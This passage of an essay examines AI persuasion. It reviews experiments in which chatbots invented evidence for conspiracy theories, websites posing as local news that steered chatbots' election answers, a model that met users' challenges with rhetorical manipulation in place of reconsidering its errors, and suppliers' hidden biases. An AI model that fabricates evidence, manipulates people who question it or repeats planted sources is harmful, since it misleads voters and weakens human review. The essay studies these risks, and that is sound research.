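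Talking to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 79%, compared with 67% for people who worked alone. Yet the AI steered them toward wrong answers about as often as right ones, and they answered about 69% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than people who had no help. Deller's argument predicts this overconfidence in people who keep treating their own conviction as good evidence.

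*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that chatbots persuaded people equally well of true and false claims when those people had little confidence in their first answer. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth. Stubbornness alone does not explain this, since people who were confident and right resisted persuasion better than people who were confident and wrong. The difference appeared only in conversations. When a persuader gave a hint but no argument, people were as easy to move away from the truth as towards it. Discussion therefore seems to help true claims, provided the listener already has some knowledge.

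This would explain why true claims did better in the quiz than in most of the conspiracy experiments. It also means that true claims have the smallest advantage with the people campaigns try hardest to persuade. A resident who has managed flats for twenty years may see what is wrong with a false claim about maintenance costs, but the undecided residents whom the union and the association most want to reach usually can't. The same researchers add that the advantage of true claims may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive, since it was already smaller for language models than for people.

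### Accurate claims for a false conclusion

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted conspiracy theories, the share of false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its success in arguing against the theories barely changed.

Some of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the chatbot didn't really argue for the theory, and often began to argue against it as it laid out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the chatbot did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its earlier effect, so false claims had apparently made it more persuasive.

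This seems to conflict with the evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product, perhaps because the two studies covered different kinds of claim. A chatbot that argues for an ordinary political position can find plenty of true material, so a false claim is just one more argument among many. True evidence for a false conspiracy theory is much scarcer, and an invented secret document may be the most convincing thing the chatbot can offer. Under the accuracy rule, the chatbot still made about 12 relevant factual claims per conversation, so it probably replaced invented evidence with weaker but accurate evidence. However, the comparison is between separately recruited groups, so it is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

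GPT-5.2 applied something like the accuracy rule without being told to. When the researchers instructed it to promote a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63%, and declined to take part in 16%. Belief fell by 14 points on average, and fewer than 4% of its claims were false. So a chatbot's behavior can make its persuasion sensitive to truth, even if its listeners can't tell true from false. The other three models in that experiment show that developers don't always build chatbots this way.

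A more basic limit of accuracy rules is that true claims can support a false conclusion. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. A chatbot arguing that governments secretly spray chemicals from aircraft could truthfully say that some governments have seeded clouds to make rain. Psychologists call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

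Selective use of true claims would be a bigger problem in the rent dispute than it was in the conspiracy experiments. Limiting GPT-4o to accurate claims raised the ratio in the table to 2.4 because conspiracy theories have so little accurate evidence behind them. The landlords and the tenants both have dozens of accurate findings to choose from. A chatbot limited to those findings could argue for either side almost as persuasively, and could leave out any that hurt its case. On policy questions like this one, an accuracy rule might teach residents more individual facts without moving their conclusions much closer to what the evidence as a whole supports.

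### Large shifts, corrections and sharing

The conspiracy experiments show an advantage for truth that is not visible in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small increases in belief. Costello and colleagues think these arguments convinced many people that the theory might have some merit, while the arguments against it persuaded fewer people but led them to abandon it more completely.

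The scale may account for part of this. Participants started at about 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points. Small shifts can also matter. A false claim that makes thousands of residents slightly more doubtful about a rent cap may change more votes than a true one that completely convinces a few dozen.

The effects of corrections are stronger evidence that true claims persuade better than false ones. In the first experiment, after a chatbot had raised people's belief in a theory, a second conversation correcting it lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment initially rated their belief that the government sprays chemicals to control people's behaviour at 49. A chatbot using fabricated evidence raised the rating to 99, and the correction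 lowered it to 10.

Learning that the chatbot had lied would alone only have removed the support its arguments gave (undercutting defeat). Participants' belief in the theory fell further than that, probably because the second chatbot also gave them evidence against it, though some may have been reacting to the deception. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims that chatbots had made while arguing against the theories, and the chatbots' effect persisted. Correcting false claims therefore undid persuasion toward a false conclusion but not toward a true one.

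Corrections outside the experiment rarely have these advantages. The experiment's corrections came immediately, answered every false claim and included an admission from the people who ran it. A resident might hear the union's correction a week after the landlords' chatbot had convinced her, or never hear it. She would also know that the union had its own interest in the matter, and the chatbot could reply to the correction.

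In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The proportion willing to share a post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini had no detectable effect.

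The gap was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the chatbot's direction. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If this also holds outside the experiment, it could help public reasoning, because true arguments would spread beyond the people the chatbot talked to more often than false ones.

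But the experiment can't separate the effect of a claim being true from the effect of it being respectable. Sharing a conspiracy theory is embarrassing in a way that opposing a rent cap isn't, so the rent dispute might show no such gap. And if people mainly avoid embarrassment, they would also hesitate to share a true claim that most people considered absurd. The posts were also imaginary, because the researchers didn't want participants to actually spread conspiracy theories.

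### What would show a lasting advantage for truth

In all of these experiments, people heard a persuader that no rival contradicted, though researchers sometimes corrected it. Much of the case for expecting truth to win in public debate depends on such rivals. To test whether they give truth an advantage, researchers would need to have two equally capable chatbots argue in front of the same people, on questions that have a known answer but that few participants could answer themselves. The researchers would randomly assign which chatbot argued for the truth and which spoke last. If people moved towards the truth even when the other chatbot could lie and had the last word, truth would have an advantage that didn't depend on a trusted referee.

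The researchers would also have to measure opinion again later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month, but that figure doesn't separate well-supported positions from badly supported ones. Suppose a true case and a false case each move residents by 10 points on the first day, but three months later residents have kept 4 points of the true case's effect and only 1 point of the false one's. An experiment that ended on the first day would find no advantage for truth, although a year of equal campaigning would move opinion towards the true case.

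Ethics makes this hard to study. Costello and colleagues had to correct participants' false beliefs straight away, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. Researchers could use harmless questions instead, such as the height of an obscure mountain, but people might defend a belief about a mountain less stubbornly than one about vaccines.

Policy questions need a different standard, because a question like whether a city should cap rents has no agreed correct answer. Researchers could ask economists who disagree about rent caps to agree on a balanced summary of the research. Some residents would read the summary and others would hear the two chatbots argue. If both groups ended up with similar opinions, the debate would have conveyed the evidence fairly well. If their opinions differed, the difference would measure the effect of the chatbots' choice of evidence, even when every claim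 was accurate.

Researchers would need to repeat such tests with each new generation of models, because a stronger chatbot can make a better case for a falsehood but should also be better at exposing one. If only one side has such a chatbot, the first effect may dominate, and truth's advantage would shrink as models improve. The advantage could grow if both sides have one, in which case the danger would come more from unequal access to persuasive AI than from the technology itself.

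## Who can use persuasive AI and who controls its accuracy

Deller's argument also holds only if AI supplies a large share of the arguments people encounter and people can't identify or check where those arguments come from. Whether both conditions are met depends on who can run the models, what their makers allow, and what people can find out about them.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could concentrate influence. Rich organisations could use more AI than their rivals, or the companies that build the models could decide which positions their models will argue for.

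### When richer users deploy more

Companies, campaigns and governments already spend heavily on persuasion, and AI could make that spending more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues think these organisations could use AI to replace the professionals they employ for text-based campaigns, because AI was more persuasive than both experts and laypeople.

In the rent dispute, the landlords' advantage might come mostly from their larger budget rather than from the chatbot. Suppose an AI conversation costs 5 cents to run, but each campaign has to spend $5 on adverts to get one resident to start talking. The tenants' union can hold 198 conversations with $1,000, while the landlords' association can hold 3,960 with $20,000. If the model were free, the union could hold only two more. Cheap models make expert advocacy affordable for everyone, but the union still has to pay for adverts to reach residents.

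Hackenburg and colleagues add that phone networks and online platforms may demand more proof of identity as AI improves, which would make it harder to deploy chatbots in bulk. That would slow both campaigns, though an organisation with lawyers and staff can probably handle verification more easily than five volunteers.

### When suppliers choose the positions

Suppliers could have a lot of influence even if both campaigns had equal access. Suppose the union and the association pay for the same model and hold the same number of conversations. If the model refuses to argue against rent caps, or does so less well, the union gains an advantage that neither side paid for.

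The association would notice a refusal on the first day and could try another supplier, but a weaker effort would be harder to spot. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured which positions models favoured when asked, then had them argue before a judge. The models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured. Yet in direct comparisons, arguments that went against a model's prior position tended to get higher ratings for quality. If the same is true of campaign chatbots, the association could read its chatbot's arguments, find them excellent, and never learn that they worked less well than the union's. These results are preliminary and may not hold for more capable models.

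Such a lean would matter more than an equally large advantage for one rich campaign, because it would affect every dispute in which people used the model. Suppose 200 cities hold referendums on rent caps, and support before the campaign is spread evenly between 40% and 60%. If a supplier's models shift 1% of all voters towards the cap, they change the result in the roughly 10 cities where support started between 49% and 50%. Nobody could detect so small a shift in any single city. Persuasion also does most damage to a majority's judgement when it pushes errors in the same direction, as it would here.

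Nobody at the company has to intend this, because training can give a model a bias that its makers never chose. Competition between suppliers would help if their models had different biases, but if they all shared the same one, campaigns could not escape it by switching suppliers. McKenna's worry about a few companies dominating the marketplace of arguments would then apply even if none of them planned to dominate it.

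### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download the model and run it. A supplier can't refuse service to someone who has a copy. If every commercial chatbot declined to argue against rent caps, the association could still run an open-weight model on a rented computer.

Open-weight models usually trail the best commercial ones, but this may matter less for persuasion than for other tasks. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España says post-training for persuasiveness matters substantially more than a model's size. A campaign could therefore make up for a smaller model with the right training data. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data behind their results but withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with each person's change in opinion could be used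 to train persuasion models. Withholding the transcripts slows imitators, but a large campaign could collect its own.

The same freedom makes it much harder to control accuracy. A supplier can instruct its model to use only accurate claims, monitor how customers use it and close the accounts of those who misuse it. Someone running a downloaded model can delete the instruction, and no one outside sees the conversations.

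The experiment in which GPT-4o had to use accurate claims suggests that the customers most affected by a supplier's accuracy rule have the strongest reason to leave. Under that rule, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, so someone who wanted to spread one would do better with any unrestricted open-weight model that raised belief more. A campaign with plenty of accurate material would lose little under the rule and have little reason to switch.

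Such rules can still help, because most people use whatever assistant is convenient, and a rule that covers it protects them from unintended errors. But wide access conflicts with central control over accuracy. Open weights give suppliers less control over which positions get a hearing, but also less power to require every campaign's chatbot to be accurate, which no one else could do.

### Influence through a chatbot's sources

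A persuader can influence what a chatbot tells people by publishing web pages for it to find, without owning, renting or modifying the chatbot. When users ask about current events, many chatbots search the web and summarise what they find.

Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that, less than two weeks before the 2026 midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site presented itself as a local news outlet, but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon and nine similar sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race, belonged to a network of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight had identified.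 NPR couldn't find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which suggests that suppliers can do something about the problem.

*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site. One man controls the site and designed it to influence chatbots' answers, a method that works for either party. In Washington Post tests that Werdmuller quotes, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

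In these cases, the company that ran the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and the people seeking to influence voters never spoke to them. A voter who is wary of campaign chatbots has no particular reason to be wary here. She could check the citation, but she would have to open the site and notice that it covers only one candidate.

How much this changes votes is unknown, because the tests counted citations instead of measuring opinions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. But according to Anthropic's figures, only a small share of conversations concern elections.

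The answers also need to be compared with what voters would have found otherwise. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. About 90% of the answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer could fail on its sources alone, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, which is still a lot for someone who wants to know how to vote.

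NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. The test was lenient towards search engines, which failed only if all the relevant links on the first page gave false information. The chatbots' better result is therefore quite strong evidence in their favour. It also suggests progress since July 2024, when the news-rating company NewsGuard found that ten leading models repeated narratives from one Russian operation about 32% of the time, according to Lawfare. However, the two tests used different questions, and propaganda that reporters already know about is easier to filter than a new site about a House race.

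Sometimes a model persuades users without anyone asking it to. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes one such case, a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a model's analysis, it often responded with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering, even when it was wrong. This makes it harder to rely on human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes, because questioning the model set off the persuasion.

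### What developers' rules and the law cover

Suppose the association's chatbot tells every resident that it is an AI working for landlords. It then argues against the rent cap using only accurate findings and leaves out everything that supports it. This case is a useful test of existing rules because the chatbot neither lies nor hides its identity, yet it could move opinion away from the evidence as a whole.

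The strictest rule comes from a company, OpenAI, whose October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. The association therefore couldn't use ChatGPT for this purpose, even if it was honest. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The December 2025 version, since reorganised, prohibits models from producing political persuasion that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups, but lets them write persuasive political content for a general audience. So the model might write the association's brief, and OpenAI would have to notice from the account's activity that the brief was part of a campaign.

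Developers have treated persuasion inconsistently in their safety frameworks, which set out how they handle the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons in the first version of its framework, in December 2023. It dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version and left the problem to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. This category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale. A single campaign about rents would fall far below that threshold.

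The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Leaving out contrary findings might impair a resident's decision, but it would be hard to show that the omission was a manipulative technique in the legal sense or that one changed opinion about rents was a significant harm.

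Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. It classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight from December 2027.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires political adverts to carry a label and the name of whoever paid for them, and it restricts the use of personal data to target people online. It covers messages designed to influence local legislation as well as elections, so it could apply to a paid campaign about rent caps. It is less clear how the regulation applies to a chatbot, because its rules suit a fixed advert better than a conversation that differs for each resident.

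California's bot law, the best known in the United States, took effect in 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and influence a sale or their vote in an election. Operators comply if they clearly disclose that the bot is a bot. The law doesn't cover attempts to influence a council's decision.

| Rule | Main target | Does open, accurate, one-sided persuasion escape? |
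|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies (2025) | Political campaigning and lobbying | No |
| Anthropic usage policy (2025) | Deception and voter targeting | Yes, if it doesn't target particular voters |
| OpenAI Model Spec (December 2025) | Manipulation tailored to people or groups | Yes, if written for a general audience |
| Google DeepMind safety framework (2025) | Manipulation with severe harm at scale | Yes |
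| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Manipulation and deception | Yes, in nearly all cases |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | Concealment | Yes |
| EU political advertising regulation | Concealment and targeting | Yes, if labelled |
| California bot law | Concealment combined with deception | Yes |

The laws do not restrict the association's chatbot, for good reason. A government that could ban one-sided argument could ban most campaigning, including its opponents' campaigning. Even a general duty to be accurate would require an official to decide what was true about rent caps.

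Only OpenAI's ban on campaigning clearly stops the association, and it would stop the union as well. The ban limits how much political persuasion, honest or not, campaigns can produce with the company's models. It is also an example of the power that worries Hackenburg and colleagues, because a private company decides who may use a powerful means of persuasion. The disclosure laws are weaker, but they still apply if a campaign switches to an open-weight model to which the supplier's rules don't apply.

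### Labels

Most of the laws rely on disclosure, which should help with Deller's problem by letting people tell AI arguments from human ones, but only if people give the labelled arguments less weight.

So far there is little sign that labels or warnings make AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. *Just the Facts* told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief in their chosen conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, and the warning had no detectable effect. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the warning could have reduced the AI's effect by up to about six points.

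In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. Both findings can be right, since someone may criticise an argument more and still end up agreeing with it. Tomaino's participants, however, argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI.

People shouldn't necessarily discount a message just because an AI wrote it. The AI in *Just the Facts* was arguing against conspiracy theories, so a warning that made people ignore it would have left them worse informed. A resident needs to know whether the source would have told her the same thing if the evidence had pointed the other way. She can judge that much better if she learns that the landlords' association instructed the chatbot to oppose the cap than if she learns only that an AI wrote the message. Naming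 the sponsor and its instructions leaves the judgement to her and gives her a reason to hear the union.

### Accuracy rules and fact-checkers

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if audiences can't recognise inaccurate claims, accuracy depends on the people who build and deploy the AI. They control it through training, instructions and oversight. This control protects residents from invented figures, but residents have to trust someone else's decision about what is accurate. It also doesn't change the association's brief, because every claim in it is accurate.

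People already disagree about who should make these decisions. NewsGuard rates news outlets on a 100-point scale and, since 2023, has licensed its ratings to AI companies that want their chatbots to avoid unreliable sources. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, criticizes the ratings for ranking Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. Whether or not the criticism is fair, people who agree with it won't consider a chatbot neutral if it uses those ratings. And if several companies rely on the same ratings, one mistake could affect all their chatbots.

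An AI fact-checker raises the same difficulty. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that both AI systems and expert consensus can make people overconfident in fallible authorities. It argues that free speech alone doesn't solve the problem either, since people can be overconfident in that process too. It recommends supporting "knowledge intermediaries" who help free debate work better. In the rent dispute, a local reporter or housing researcher might do this by explaining why the union's and association's figures differ, without announcing a verdict.

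People can move their trust to another system without losing epistemic autonomy. A resident could rely on a fact-checker as the patient with a tumour relies on her doctor, if she knew how often it had been right, who paid for it and what would show that it was wrong.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an AI people rely on for knowledge should demonstrate competence, make claims that others can test and, if wrong, disprove, and behave as a responsible source. They also propose technical systems for tracing where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience. They think an AI can deserve trust without understanding the truth, provided it reliably tracks it.

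Tracing would have helped with the Kalamazoo Beacon if a user could have seen at once that the site was months old or covered only one candidate. Competence is harder to show on questions like rent caps, where there are no agreed answers to score the AI against. All of the paper's contributors work at Google, which supplies such systems. That doesn't make the standards wrong, but people would have little reason to rely on the test results unless an outside body did the testing.

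### Tools that present both sides

An AI that presents both sides does not have to declare a winner. It counters selective argument directly, because a resident hears what the landlords left out of their brief. But the designer still chooses which arguments to include, how strongly to put them and in what order. Order alone can matter. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the model that spoke second had an advantage. A tool that always put the case against rent caps last could favour the landlords even if both summaries were equally good. Designers can fix this by randomising the order, but a biased choice of arguments is harder to fix.

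Designers may also be tempted to steer people for their own good. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) compares AI guidance with "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that are meant to improve people's decisions without restricting their options. A tool that nudged residents towards the better-supported view of rent caps might raise the share who were right without their having assessed the reasons. The same technique would work equally well for a designer who was wrong.

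Deliberation tools try to help people reason with one another instead. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and that deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens discusses an issue, rarely involve more than a few hundred people. Both need trained facilitators and other costly support. Public comment periods can include everyone, but people state their views without answering each other, and officials struggle to learn much from thousands of repetitive submissions.

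Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI for three of the expensive jobs: prompting people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic, summarising and grouping thousands of contributions, and moderating discussions. People would still form the opinions and make the decisions. Some existing platforms also limit how often anyone can comment, or require participants to engage with other people's views before adding their own.

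These features would help the councillor with thousands of submissions. A limit on comments would stop the association from winning by sending the most, if the platform could tell real residents from fake ones. Requiring replies would force each side to address the other's evidence, so a one-sided brief would attract answers. This comes closest, of the available defences, to restoring people's own judgement, because it gives them objections to consider rather than a verdict.

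The summary is the weakest part. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to underrepresent minority views, and a councillor who reads only the summary can't see what it left out. She could check it by reading a random sample of submissions herself. If 12 of 100 raised a problem that the summary omitted, she would know not to rely on it. She would still depend on the tool for most of the reading, but she would have an independent reason to trust or distrust it.

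Getting people to take part may be just as hard. Deliberation is slow, and Enríquez and colleagues warn that users may prefer validation to challenge. A landlord who wants to hear that rent caps always fail won't choose a tool that makes him answer tenants. A council could build such a tool into its own consultation, where people have a reason to use it, but it has no such influence over private conversations with chatbots.

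### Research, education and policy

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* ends with proposals for research, education and policy. These would have to do different things to answer Deller's argument in the rest of the paper.

If research showed developers how to train models to be truthful on subjects where raters can't judge accuracy, an AI's persuasiveness would again be evidence for its claims. People could keep relying on arguments as they do now, without having to identify the source or check every figure. They would still depend on developers to use these methods, and open-weight models might be trained without them.

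Teaching people to evaluate arguments would help against weak ones, but Deller's scenario concerns arguments good enough to convince experts. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* adds that education about misinformation can overburden citizens, who can't investigate every claim they hear. Education would probably be more useful if it taught people to recognise when being convinced isn't enough, such as when a source has chosen its facts to suit a client, and how to find a source with different interests. A resident who asked the union for its best reply to the landlords' strongest point would be using her own judgement, and asking would take her a few minutes.

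Disclosure laws try to reduce unidentified persuasion, but policy could also address the power of suppliers. A regulator could require large developers to test whether their models argue equally well for both sides of contested questions. Researchers would randomly assign people to hear the same model argue for or against a rent cap, for example, and publish the difference in effect. A gap wouldn't prove bias, since one side might have better evidence. But if one company's model showed a large gap and its competitors' models didn't, campaigns on both sides would know before they chose a supplier.
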